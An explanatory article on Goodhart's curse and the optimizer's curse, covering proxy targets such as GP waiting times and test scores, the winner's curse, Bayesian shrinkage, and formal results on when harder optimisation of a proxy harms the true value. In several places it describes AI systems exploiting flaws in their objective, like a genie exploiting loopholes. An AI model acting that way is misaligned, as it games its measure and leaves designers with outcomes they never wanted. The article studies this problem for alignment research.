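# Goodhart's curse and mild optimisation: why an AI should treat its objective as an uncertain estimate

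## What is Goodhart's curse?

Goodhart's curse is the tendency of an optimiser with an imperfect measure of value to choose options whose measured value is too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers want), coined the term in his essay *Goodhart's Curse*. The term combines two older ideas, Goodhart's law from economics and the optimizer's curse from decision analysis. Goodhart's law is that measures stop working once people use them as targets. The optimizer's curse is the disappointment that follows when someone picks the option with the highest estimate. The combination matters for AI because designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give a system a stand-in, and the system then searches for whatever scores best on it.

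### A target for doctors' appointments

From 2000, the British government set a target that no patient should wait more than 48 hours to see a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, or more than 24 hours to see a member of the primary care staff, such as a nurse. Practices that met the target could earn extra money. By 2005, data from the practices showed 99.9% of patients within the target times, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019), but only 74% of patients reported seeing a doctor within 48 hours.

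Part of the explanation is that many practices had replaced advance booking with a "book on the day" system to meet the target, as Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* reported. Slots that nobody can reserve in advance stay free until the morning, so a practice using this system can nearly always offer an appointment within 48 hours, but patients can't book one for the following week. The Independent's *Complaints over GP appointments still await a cure* covered a Healthcare Commission poll of almost 117,000 people, in which 30% could not book three or more working days ahead. Tony Blair, then prime minister, learned of the problem on live television in 2005, when an audience member named Diana Church complained about it. The Independent's *Targets for GPs to see patients within 48 hours may be scrapped* described him as baffled.

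The usual retelling oversimplifies the case. The doctors' union blamed the booking trouble on a shortage of GPs. Meade and Brown (2006), in *Improving access for patients*, surveyed practices in the west of Northern Ireland and found that 53 of the 54 with a booking system still took bookings more than two days ahead, though the answers came from the practices' own managers. They also cite a Healthcare Commission finding that 13% of patients had waited longer than two working days by choice, for a particular doctor or a better time, while 12% had waited because they could not get an earlier appointment. So some of the gap between 99.9% and 74% reflects patients' choices rather than failure. The Health Foundation notes that patients at practices that adopted the government's recommended booking model did get slightly faster appointments, with little or no difference in their satisfaction.

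The government wanted a service that suits patients, with quick appointments when they are ill, advance booking when they plan ahead, and a doctor they know if that matters to them. How well the service does this is the true value, V. Nobody could observe V directly, but the government could observe a proxy, U, which is the share of patients with access to an appointment within 48 hours. Both V and U are utility functions, rules that give every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An AI system given the utility function U prefers outcomes with higher U, whatever else is true of them.

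Before the target existed, a short wait was probably a reasonable estimate of good service, meaning a usable guess at a quantity nobody can see. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "open the diary only on the day". Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high U. One way to measure it for an AI system is to count the options the system compares.

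### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the statistical relationships that a central bank might use to guide British monetary policy. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Critics later used the remark against the Thatcher government, which tried to run monetary policy by setting targets for the money supply. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

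Campbell's law, some versions of which date to 1969, may have come before Goodhart's. It holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. Goodhart seems bemused by his fame. He told the interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data* that people know him better for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

The GP figures only hint at how far a measure can drift, because nobody had a second measure of V to compare them with. School testing offers something closer to one. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American urban district that published its schools' results on a commercial test. When the district switched to a new test after 1986, the median school's third-grade mathematics score fell by about half a school year, from a grade equivalent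 of 4.25 to 3.7. By 1990 the official score had climbed back to 4.3.

The researchers then gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median score was 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 result, even though pupils had improved on the official test. To check whether pupils were simply not trying on a test without consequences, the researchers also gave some of them a parallel form of the current official test. Those scores were within about a month of the official ones, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. In reading, old-test scores fell by a similar amount, but official scores had barely risen since the switch, so there was little false recovery to expose.

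### From the law to the curse

Goodhart's curse is Yudkowsky's argument that an agent that optimises an objective U for its own sake, instead of the objective V its designers had in mind, will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V. The argument builds on the optimizer's curse, the result that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. Stories about Goodhart's law usually involve people who game a number, such as practice managers, teachers or accountants, but Goodhart's curse doesn't require them.

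The reason is visible in an identity:

U = V + (U − V)

An option can rank high on U because it is good, because U overrates it, or both. An agent that looks only at U cannot tell these cases apart and has no reason to try. Ranking by U is therefore partly ranking by error, and overrated options concentrate at the top of the list, where the agent picks.

Yudkowsky compares the agent to a genie that exploits the loopholes in a wish without any desire to thwart the wisher. The agent looks for very large values of U, and loopholes are unusually likely to produce them. The surgery shows the same thing on a small scale. The practice might have had to find another doctor to raise V, but it could raise U − V just by closing the diary. A computer program with no concept of a patient would also have closed the diary if it compared the two plans by cost and by the 48-hour figure.

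Goodhart's curse can also affect an agent that never lists its options and compares them. Many learning systems improve by small steps in whichever direction raises U. If U is wrong somewhere, a step can raise it by increasing the error as readily as by increasing real value. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be worst where the system learned its designers' values poorly, since the largest errors are likely to be there.

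### Four ways a proxy fails

"Goodhart's law" has come to cover several different failures. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguished four. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them simple models and subdivided some. Garrabrant illustrates each of the four with a basketball example, since height is a fairly good proxy for ability in basketball.

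In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus noise, U = V + X. Selecting for large U also selects for large X, so V will predictably fall short of U. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but the best player at the time of Garrabrant's post was 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this form "cannot be avoided", because every inexact measure has it. It is also the mildest form. If nothing else is wrong, the option with the highest U is still the best bet, though the chooser will overestimate its value.

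Extremal Goodhart is worse. People observe the link between U and V in ordinary conditions, but very high U may occur only in unusual conditions, where the link may not hold. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version. Suppose U and V are normally distributed and positively correlated, but only points inside some large circle around the origin are possible. Draw k points at random and keep the one with the highest U. At first, increasing k raises both U and V. As k grows without limit, though, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle where U is largest, and V is zero there. The correlation among ordinary points is as strong as before, but it no longer matters because the circle's boundary now determines which point is chosen.

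Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this kind of failure can happen. Someone may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through a short stretch of a curve, and selection then picks points outside that stretch. Or the world may behave differently beyond some threshold, as wind does above a certain altitude.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone raises the proxy, U, in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that basketball players are tall. A problem is of this form if it goes away when one selects cases that already have a high U instead of forcing U up.

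Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own aims learns what the proxy is and manipulates it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. One variety, the cobra effect, is named after a story about colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The GP target fits that variety well. The government paid practices based on a number, and the practices changed how far ahead patients could book, which the government had treated as fixed.

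Garrabrant regards the adversarial form as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that regression to the mean does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as a point about history. However, the regressional form is essential to Goodhart's curse, since Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, equate that form with the optimizer's curse.

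Goodhart's curse mainly involves the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law. The regressional form explains why errors gather among the top-scoring options, and the extremal form explains how the result can be ruinous rather than merely disappointing. Neither requires someone gaming the measure or a confusion about cause and effect. Demski and Garrabrant add that a sufficiently large and rich space of options will contain some that themselves carry out adversarial strategies, so a strong enough search can find adversaries even if none existed outside it.

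### Why greater capability is expected to make it worse

A more capable optimiser considers more options, so U is more likely to badly overrate at least one of them. It can also find smaller flaws in U. A practice manager may think of half a dozen ways to run an appointment book, while a system that searches millions of policies can exploit a quirk in the definition of "appointment" that no manager would have noticed.

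The four forms also tend to appear at different strengths of optimisation. Demski and Garrabrant give the rough order, from weakest to strongest, as regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. This makes it harder to test a system before relying on it, because the proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation. Good behaviour from a weak system is then poor evidence about a stronger one with the same objective.

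A more capable system makes better estimates, which shrinks some of its errors but not all of them. To distinguish the two kinds, Yudkowsky introduces a third quantity, the formal target T. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a copy of the essay on another site, defines T as what the designers formally told the AI to align with, in the hope that it means V, and U as the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns, U approaches T, but this learning does not bring T closer to V. If ministers had defined good access as whatever a patient survey reports, more data would have improved the forecast of the survey results without fixing any flaws in the questionnaire.

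All this is expected rather than proven. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. He also notes that in a simple case, where U and V are correlated and normally distributed, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. Researchers are still studying when optimisation helps the true goal and when it harms it. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi approach this question by asking what part causality plays.

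Proposed remedies fall into two families. Objective uncertainty gives the agent a probability distribution over possible objectives, so that it treats U as an estimate and can be cautious about options whose value it has little evidence about. Mild optimisation limits how strongly the agent optimises U, for instance by letting it accept an option that is good enough.

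## Why does picking the highest estimate lead to disappointment?

The optimizer's curse is the part of Goodhart's curse that has a proof. The proof is a few lines long and assumes only that the estimates are right on average. Bidders at auctions encountered the same effect decades before it had this name.

### The winner's curse

In 1971, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield claimed that oil companies kept earning less than they expected from offshore drilling leases, which they bought at auction. Each company bid based on its estimate of how much oil lay under a tract. The oil was worth about the same to every bidder, so the winner was usually a company that had overestimated the amount, a problem known as the winner's curse.

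*Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of an auction for an item worth $10 to everyone, where each bidder bids $10 plus a random error. Each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, so each bid is right on average. But the winner probably bid too much. A careful bidder therefore bids less than her own estimate, because winning would mean that everyone else thought the item was worth less. The more rivals she has, the larger this discount should be.

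The effect does not depend on competition. A person who makes ten estimates and picks the highest is in the same position as the winner among ten bidders who make one estimate each.

### Three options worth nothing

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The true value of option i, Vᵢ, is what the analysts would find with unlimited time and money. The estimate, Uᵢ, is what they find with the budget they have. An executive picks option k, which has the highest estimate. Her disappointment is Uₖ − Vₖ, the value she expected minus the value she got.

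Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of three random draws. If F(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all three do is F(x)³. Each estimate is below zero half the time, so the highest of the three is below zero only one time in eight.

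The highest estimate averages 0.85. Since every option is worth 0, the executive is disappointed by 0.85 on average, or 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. If that standard deviation were $1 million, she would overestimate the value of her choice by $850,000 on average.

When the errors are normally distributed, the disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty options it is about 2, a case that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. With a thousand it is about 3.2.

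### The proof

Let m be the option that is truly best, which the executive cannot identify for certain. Her disappointment splits into two parts:

Uₖ − Vₖ = (Uₖ − Vₘ) + (Vₘ − Vₖ)

The part Vₘ − Vₖ is missed value, the amount by which her choice is worse than the best option, so it is never negative.

The part Uₖ − Vₘ is overshoot, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option. It can be negative in a particular case, but not on average. Uₖ is at least as high as Uₘ because option k has the highest estimate. Uₘ equals Vₘ on average because the estimates are unbiased, so Uₖ is at least Vₘ on average.

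Expected disappointment is therefore zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that it is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option. The result holds even if the errors are correlated or not normally distributed, or if some estimates are noisier than others.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, which in this setting means that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The paper also links the bias to overfitting in machine learning. Training picks the model that scores best on the training data, but that score is partly due to fitting chance patterns in the data, so the model does worse on new data.

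### When the options really differ

Three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same errors as before. As the separation Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks.

The figures in the 2006 paper showed it shrinking much too fast. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler attribute this to an error in their simulation model and thank Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants for noticing it.

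| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of Δ = 1, the executive picks the best option 73% of the time, but her expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the printed 0.22. The correction doesn't explain the mistake further, but the printed numbers match the overshoot alone, which is the average winning estimate of 1.22 minus the best option's value of 1. Because she sometimes picks the wrong option, her choice is worth only about 0.68 on average. That is 0.32 less than the best option, and adding this missed value to the overshoot gives 0.54.

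*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the original page with the uncorrected column of figures. Anyone who relies on that column will wrongly conclude that a modest gap between options nearly removes the curse. More than half of the disappointment remains when the gap is as large as the typical error.

Shared errors reduce the curse too. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is right on average. Rival plans for developing one oil field, for example, may all use the same guess about how much oil there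 is. A wrong guess shifts all the estimates together, so it changes their order less than separate errors would.

According to Yudkowsky, someone who searches a large number of options can avoid disappointment if the estimates are very precise, the errors are mostly shared, or the best options lead by more than the errors. Otherwise, the chooser needs to know what such options are usually worth and how noisy each estimate is.

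### Noisy options win too often

So far, every estimate has been equally noisy. In that case, as with regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and only the forecast of its value is wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this point in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

Gelman came to the problem independently. In 2007, he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", about estimating the value of a tree made up of many separate choices between two options. Adding up the estimates of the winning options gives too high a total. Gelman thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better because it makes a much stronger case that the problem matters. Their paper also covers choices among many options with different levels of uncertainty, where the curse can lead someone to pick the wrong option.

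Yudkowsky gives an example of this with ten possible actions, each with an unbiased estimate of its value. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100.

One of the five bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. The highest of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate among the good actions is about 10 + 1.16 × 2 = $12.33. To exceed that, a bad action needs an error of more than $32.33, or 0.32 standard deviations. A single bad action falls short about 62.7% of the time, so all five fall short about 0.627⁵, or 10%, of the time.

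The highest estimate averages about $99, but the action it belongs to is worth about −$17 on average. Picking one of the ten actions at random would have averaged −$5, so choosing the highest estimate made the result worse here. This example doesn't show whether optimising is generally worse than not optimising.

The bad actions in this example are both noisier and worse, but a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, shows that noise alone can lead to bad choices. A charity evaluator compares 30 programmes, whose true effects all come from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 lives saved per million dollars and a standard deviation of 100. Fifteen are "grounded", with an error of 50 lives, and fifteen are "speculative", with an error of 200. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the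 wrong choice. Funding the top grounded programme instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

The speculative programmes are no worse as a group, but the evaluator learns less about them, so the one with the highest estimate is often mediocre. Denrell and Liu's 2012 paper similarly found that top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that the same problem affects comparisons between AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, and cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much better known.

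### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value. Before seeing the estimate, the chooser has a prior, a probability distribution over what options of this kind are worth. The chooser updates the prior on the estimate using Bayes' rule, then ranks options by the mean of the resulting distribution, called the posterior.

With normal errors and a normal prior, the posterior mean M is a weighted average:

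M = αU + (1 − α)μ, where α = s² / (s² + σ²)

Here μ is the prior mean, s is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. When the estimate is precise, α is close to 1 and M stays close to U. As the estimate gets noisier, α falls towards 0 and M moves towards μ, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

For example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 5 with an error of 2.

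- For A, α = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the estimate shrinks from 3 to 2.4.
- For B, α = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate shrinks from 5 to 1.0.

The ranking reverses, and B would need an estimate above 12 to beat A. If both estimates were equally noisy, they would shrink by the same factor and the higher one would still rank higher. Shrinkage therefore changes the decision only when the estimates differ in how noisy they are or when the chooser expected different things of the options beforehand.

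Yudkowsky's ten actions show a larger reversal. Suppose the agent uses a normal prior with the mean and standard deviation of their true values, −$5 and $15. An estimate of $12.33 for a good action barely changes, to about $12, while an estimate of $100 for a bad one shrinks to about −$3. A bad action would need an estimate of more than $750 for the agent to choose it, which will practically never happen.

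The two kinds of programme in titotal's simulation have the same shrinkage factors as A and B, 0.8 and 0.2. With shrinkage, the evaluator picked a grounded programme 90% of the time. It chose correctly between the top grounded and the top speculative programme about 75% of the time, up from about 30% without shrinkage. It also saved more lives on average than always funding the top grounded programme, because the evaluator could still pick a speculative programme with a high enough estimate.

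### Why shrinkage removes the disappointment

The proof is even shorter than the proof of the curse. Let U now stand for all the estimates together, and let Mᵢ be the posterior mean of option i, which is the average of Vᵢ given U. The chooser picks the option k with the highest M. Once she has seen U, there is nothing random left about which option k is or what Mₖ is. The average true value of that option, given U, is Mₖ by definition. So for any set of estimates she might see:

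E[Vₖ − Mₖ | U] = Mₖ − Mₖ = 0

Averaging over all possible sets of estimates still gives zero. She gets, on average, what she expected.

The same reasoning shows that she also chooses better. Smith and Winkler did not address this explicitly, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* does. Any other rule that uses the same estimates, such as picking the highest U, makes some choice j. The average true value of k minus that of j is the average of Mₖ − Mⱼ, which is never negative because k has the highest M.

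This is consistent with the earlier result that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment, because the two results use different senses of "unbiased". A raw estimate is right on average given the true value, so across many options worth exactly 1, the estimates average 1. A posterior mean is right on average given the data, which means that the true values of many options with a posterior mean of 1 average 1. The chooser knows the data but not the true values, so she needs an estimate that is right on average given the data.

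### When the chooser misjudges the noise

The guarantee holds only if the prior and the error variances are right. Suppose the chooser believes that the standard deviation of B's error is 0.5 when it is really 2. She shrinks B's estimate from 5 to 4.0 instead of 1.0, so she picks B over A. On average, she gets 1.0 instead of the 4.0 she expected, and A would have given her 2.4.

A wide search makes such mistakes matter more. Suppose an agent compares 1,010 options whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. It assumes that the error in every estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it multiplies each estimate by 0.8. That assumption is correct for 1,000 of the options, but for the other ten the standard deviation is 2.

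- The shrunken estimates of the 1,000 well-understood options have a standard deviation of 0.89, and the highest is about 2.9.
- The shrunken estimates of the ten misjudged options have a standard deviation of 1.79. Each has about a 95% chance of staying below 2.9, so all ten do so only about 58% of the time.

The agent therefore picks a misjudged option about 40% of the time, although only 1% of the options are misjudged. When it does, the option is worth on average a quarter of what the agent expects, because the right factor was 0.2, not 0.8.

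Yudkowsky argues more generally that if the prior or the variance estimates contain large flaws somewhere, a search over a very wide space of possibilities will tend to find and magnify them. Shrinkage moves the problem from errors in the estimates to errors in the agent's beliefs about those errors. This is an improvement if the agent knows its instruments well. It is harder to say whether Bayesian methods are enough when the agent is uncertain about the objective itself.

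A very wide prior gives almost no protection, though it might look like a modest choice for someone who knows little. As s grows, α approaches 1 and the posterior mean approaches the raw estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes it as puzzling that the method could still be unbiased in that case. It can be, because if true values really are so widely spread, errors seldom change which option comes first. If the prior is wide but the true values are close together, the method is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and the curse returns almost in full.

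In practice, neither spread is easy to measure, because an evaluator sees only estimates, whose spread mixes real differences with errors. As titotal notes, good data on true effects exist mostly in cases that had little uncertainty to begin with. Errors may also be correlated, in which case someone who assumes they are independent will correct too much.

GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for reasons like these. It does discount some uncertain results, such as the effect of deworming programmes on income, where the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. It multiplies that estimated effect by 0.13. GiveWell also believes its close scrutiny of each programme already reduces the curse. titotal doubts that this is enough, since a programme that stays much more uncertain than others after the same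 scrutiny still has an unfair advantage in the ranking.

### A second opinion

Another remedy needs no prior. The chooser gets two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, picks a winner using one set, and uses the other to estimate the winner's value. The errors that helped the option win are independent of the error in its second estimate, so the second estimate is right on average.

Machine learning researchers do this when they choose a model on one set of data and test it on another. Saving data for the test leaves them less for choosing the model. The test also corrects only the forecast, not the choice. In Yudkowsky's example, a second estimate would show that the winner is probably bad, but only after the agent had chosen it. If the agent then used the second set of estimates to choose again, it would need a third set for an unbiased forecast.

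The curse also affects how some algorithms learn. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It updates each estimate using the highest of its current estimates for the next step, which tends to be too high even if each one is unbiased. The computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates, picks the best action with one and takes that action's value from the other. In his experiments, it converged faster than Q-learning.

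### Shrinkage in A/B testing

Technology companies now use these corrections on a large scale. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old one. It then launches the changes that did well. If it uses the same tests to estimate the total gain from those launches, the estimate will be too high.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few checks on real data. It uses 167 experiments at Meta that also had a replication. The average error of the raw estimates was 1.28 (in thousandths). Shrinking them all under a single prior cut it to 1.12, and the paper's own method, which adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, cut it to 1.01, about a fifth below the raw figure. The raw estimates' 90% confidence intervals already had 92%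 coverage, so they did not need fixing.

A longer paper with the same title, by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), explains when a Bayesian estimate needs a further correction for selection. The estimate needs no further correction if a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, for the reason in the proof above. But if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that the change passed, the estimate does need correcting, because it ignores the failures. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the company's aim, because reducing regret and reducing each of two versions of the winner's curse require different corrections.

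Meta's method also corrects very high estimates less than the standard formula does. The standard formula assumes a fixed normal prior, so it shrinks an estimate twice as large by twice as much. Under Meta's method, the correction approaches zero as the estimate becomes extreme, because the prior allows for rare, very large effects and an extreme estimate is evidence of one. For example, if the prior variance and error variance are both 1, the standard formula shrinks an estimate of 10 to 5, while Meta's method shrinks it only to about 9.6.

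This is reasonable for a company that runs randomised experiments on its users and can calculate its sampling error. It would be dangerous for an agent that sometimes makes huge errors without knowing it, because those errors would produce the extreme estimates that the method leaves alone. How far to trust an extreme estimate depends on whether extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, and we cannot determine that from the estimates alone.

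## When does optimising a proxy harder make the real outcome worse?

The optimizer's curse predicts that a chooser will get less than she expected, but it is easily read as a stronger warning that trying to optimise makes failure more likely. Gordon Seidoh Worley gave this stronger warning about AI in August 2019, in a post listed on the LessWrong forum's index page for Goodhart's Law. He argued that the curse applies whenever an agent uses an imperfect measure to prefer one option to another, so optimising less hard reduces the effect without removing it. He expected most existing proposals for aligning AI to fail once optimisation became strong enough.

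Several readers objected. One said that an optimiser may be disappointed and still do better, on average, than people who optimised less hard or not at all. Another imagined an AI that picks the better of two options without estimating how good either is. This AI can't be disappointed, because it never predicts a value. But it makes the same choices as an ordinary AI with the same objective, so it is just as dangerous if that objective is wrong. Worley replied that he suspected something like the curse also affects rankings, though he knew of no proof.

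The readers were right about the optimizer's curse. Disappointment is the gap between U and V for the chosen option, while harm depends only on V. Harder optimisation does harm if it selects options with a lower average V than weaker optimisation would. Worley also argued that errors compound over a series of choices, until the agent ends up worse off than if it had never started. That can happen, but it doesn't follow from the curse alone, because it also depends on how large the errors get and which options have them.

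### When more selection keeps helping

In the simplest model, the proxy U is the true value V plus an error X. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) treat optimisation as keeping only the options whose U is above a cut-off t, and examine how the average V of those options changes as t rises.

Suppose V and X are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shrinkage formula then halves every score, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

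An option that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. It falls short of its score by 3, compared with 2 for an option that scores 4, but it is still the better option. It is also much harder to find, since about one option in 430 scores 4 or more and only about one in 90,000 scores 6 or more. Searching more options increases the average shortfall, but it also increases the average value of the option chosen. The best-scoring of ten random options is worth 1.09 on average, and the best-scoring of a thousand is worth 2.29.

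Normal distributions fall off very quickly, so a moderate amount of both value and error is much more common than an extreme amount of either. A score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a value of 0 and an error of 4.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign Goodhart. U does become less informative about V among the selected options. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all options, but only about 0.13 among those that score above 10, because their scores hardly differ. The average V of these options is still about 5, so the low correlation alone doesn't mean that the proxy has failed.

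The good case also survives some dependence between V and X. If they are jointly normal, the average V at a high cut-off t is about:

t × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for cases where V varies more than X. The numerator is the covariance of U and V, so the average falls with t only if U and V were negatively correlated from the start. So when all the variables are jointly normal, a proxy that helps under weak optimisation also helps under strong optimisation.

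### A raffle with too many prizes

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, describes a raffle in which more options make the result worse. The winner may choose any prize and takes the one with the highest estimated value. One prize is a book worth 10, and the others are widgets worth 1 each. The winner's estimates are all unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

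| Number of widgets | Chance of taking a widget | Average value of the chosen prize | Average value of a random prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 68% | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.04 | 1.01 |

With a hundred widgets, the winner usually takes a widget, because at least one of them probably looks better than the book. Choosing the prize with the highest estimate still beats choosing at random in every row, so the readers' reply to Worley holds in that sense. But the winner would have done better with fewer prizes to choose from.

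Each row adds only bad prizes, but a wider search can do worse even when the prizes stay the same. Suppose there are always 1,000 widgets and one book. A winner who examines 100 prizes at random sees the book only about a tenth of the time, and her choice is worth 1.29 on average. A winner who examines all 1,001 always sees the book, but her choice is worth only 1.04 on average.

In Turner's raffle, unlike the benign case, the size of the error depends on the kind of prize. Shrinkage would help only if the winner knew that the widget estimates were noisier.

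### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors that are independent of value can also do harm if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. With V standard normal as before, the table compares a standard normal error with an error from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The t distribution is also bell-shaped, but for large x the chance of an error above x falls only in proportion to 1/x².

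| Cut-off on U | Average V with normal error | Average V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a little selection helps, but more selection undoes the gain. Once the cut-off reaches 100, the selected options are worth hardly more than random ones, whose average value is 0.

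To see why, suppose one option has a value of 0 and another has a value of 3. To score above 100, the first needs an error above 100 and the second needs an error above 97. With the heavy tail, an error above 97 is only about 6% more likely than one above 100, so the better option has almost no advantage, and a score above 100 is almost no evidence of value. With the normal error and a cut-off of 4, the same difference in value is decisive, because the better option needs an error above 1, which is about 5,000 times more likely than an error above 4.

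Thomas and Kwa prove this for a broad class of distributions. They assume that V and X are independent and that X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it. They also assume that the tail of V is thinner than the tail of X by somewhat more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the average V of the selected options returns to the average V of all options as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends this analysis to language models trained with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point.

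A converse has also been proved. If the tail of the error X is thinner than any exponential, as it is for normal or bounded errors, and the true value V has no upper limit, then the average V of the selected options grows without limit as selection gets stronger, whatever the shape of V's tail. If both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier. When V has a sufficiently heavier tail, strong selection picks options with high V rather than large errors.

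Thomas and Kwa call the bad case "catastrophic". A commenter objected that if strong optimisation only brings the average back to where it started, a company might conclude that the worst case is harmless. When the error is independent of V, selecting for U above t can't lower the average V, because for any given error it only requires V to be above some number. The reply was that the term alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a new task completely loses its ability at an old one, and that a random outcome could be terrible if the system choosing it were powerful enough.

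El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate cases in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal from cases in which it is harmful. They call the first weak Goodhart and the second strong Goodhart, and they prove that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi later gave formal definitions of four outcomes:

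| Outcome | What happens as the cut-off on U rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | U stays positively correlated with V among the selected options, and their average V approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but average V still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average V stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average V falls towards its minimum |

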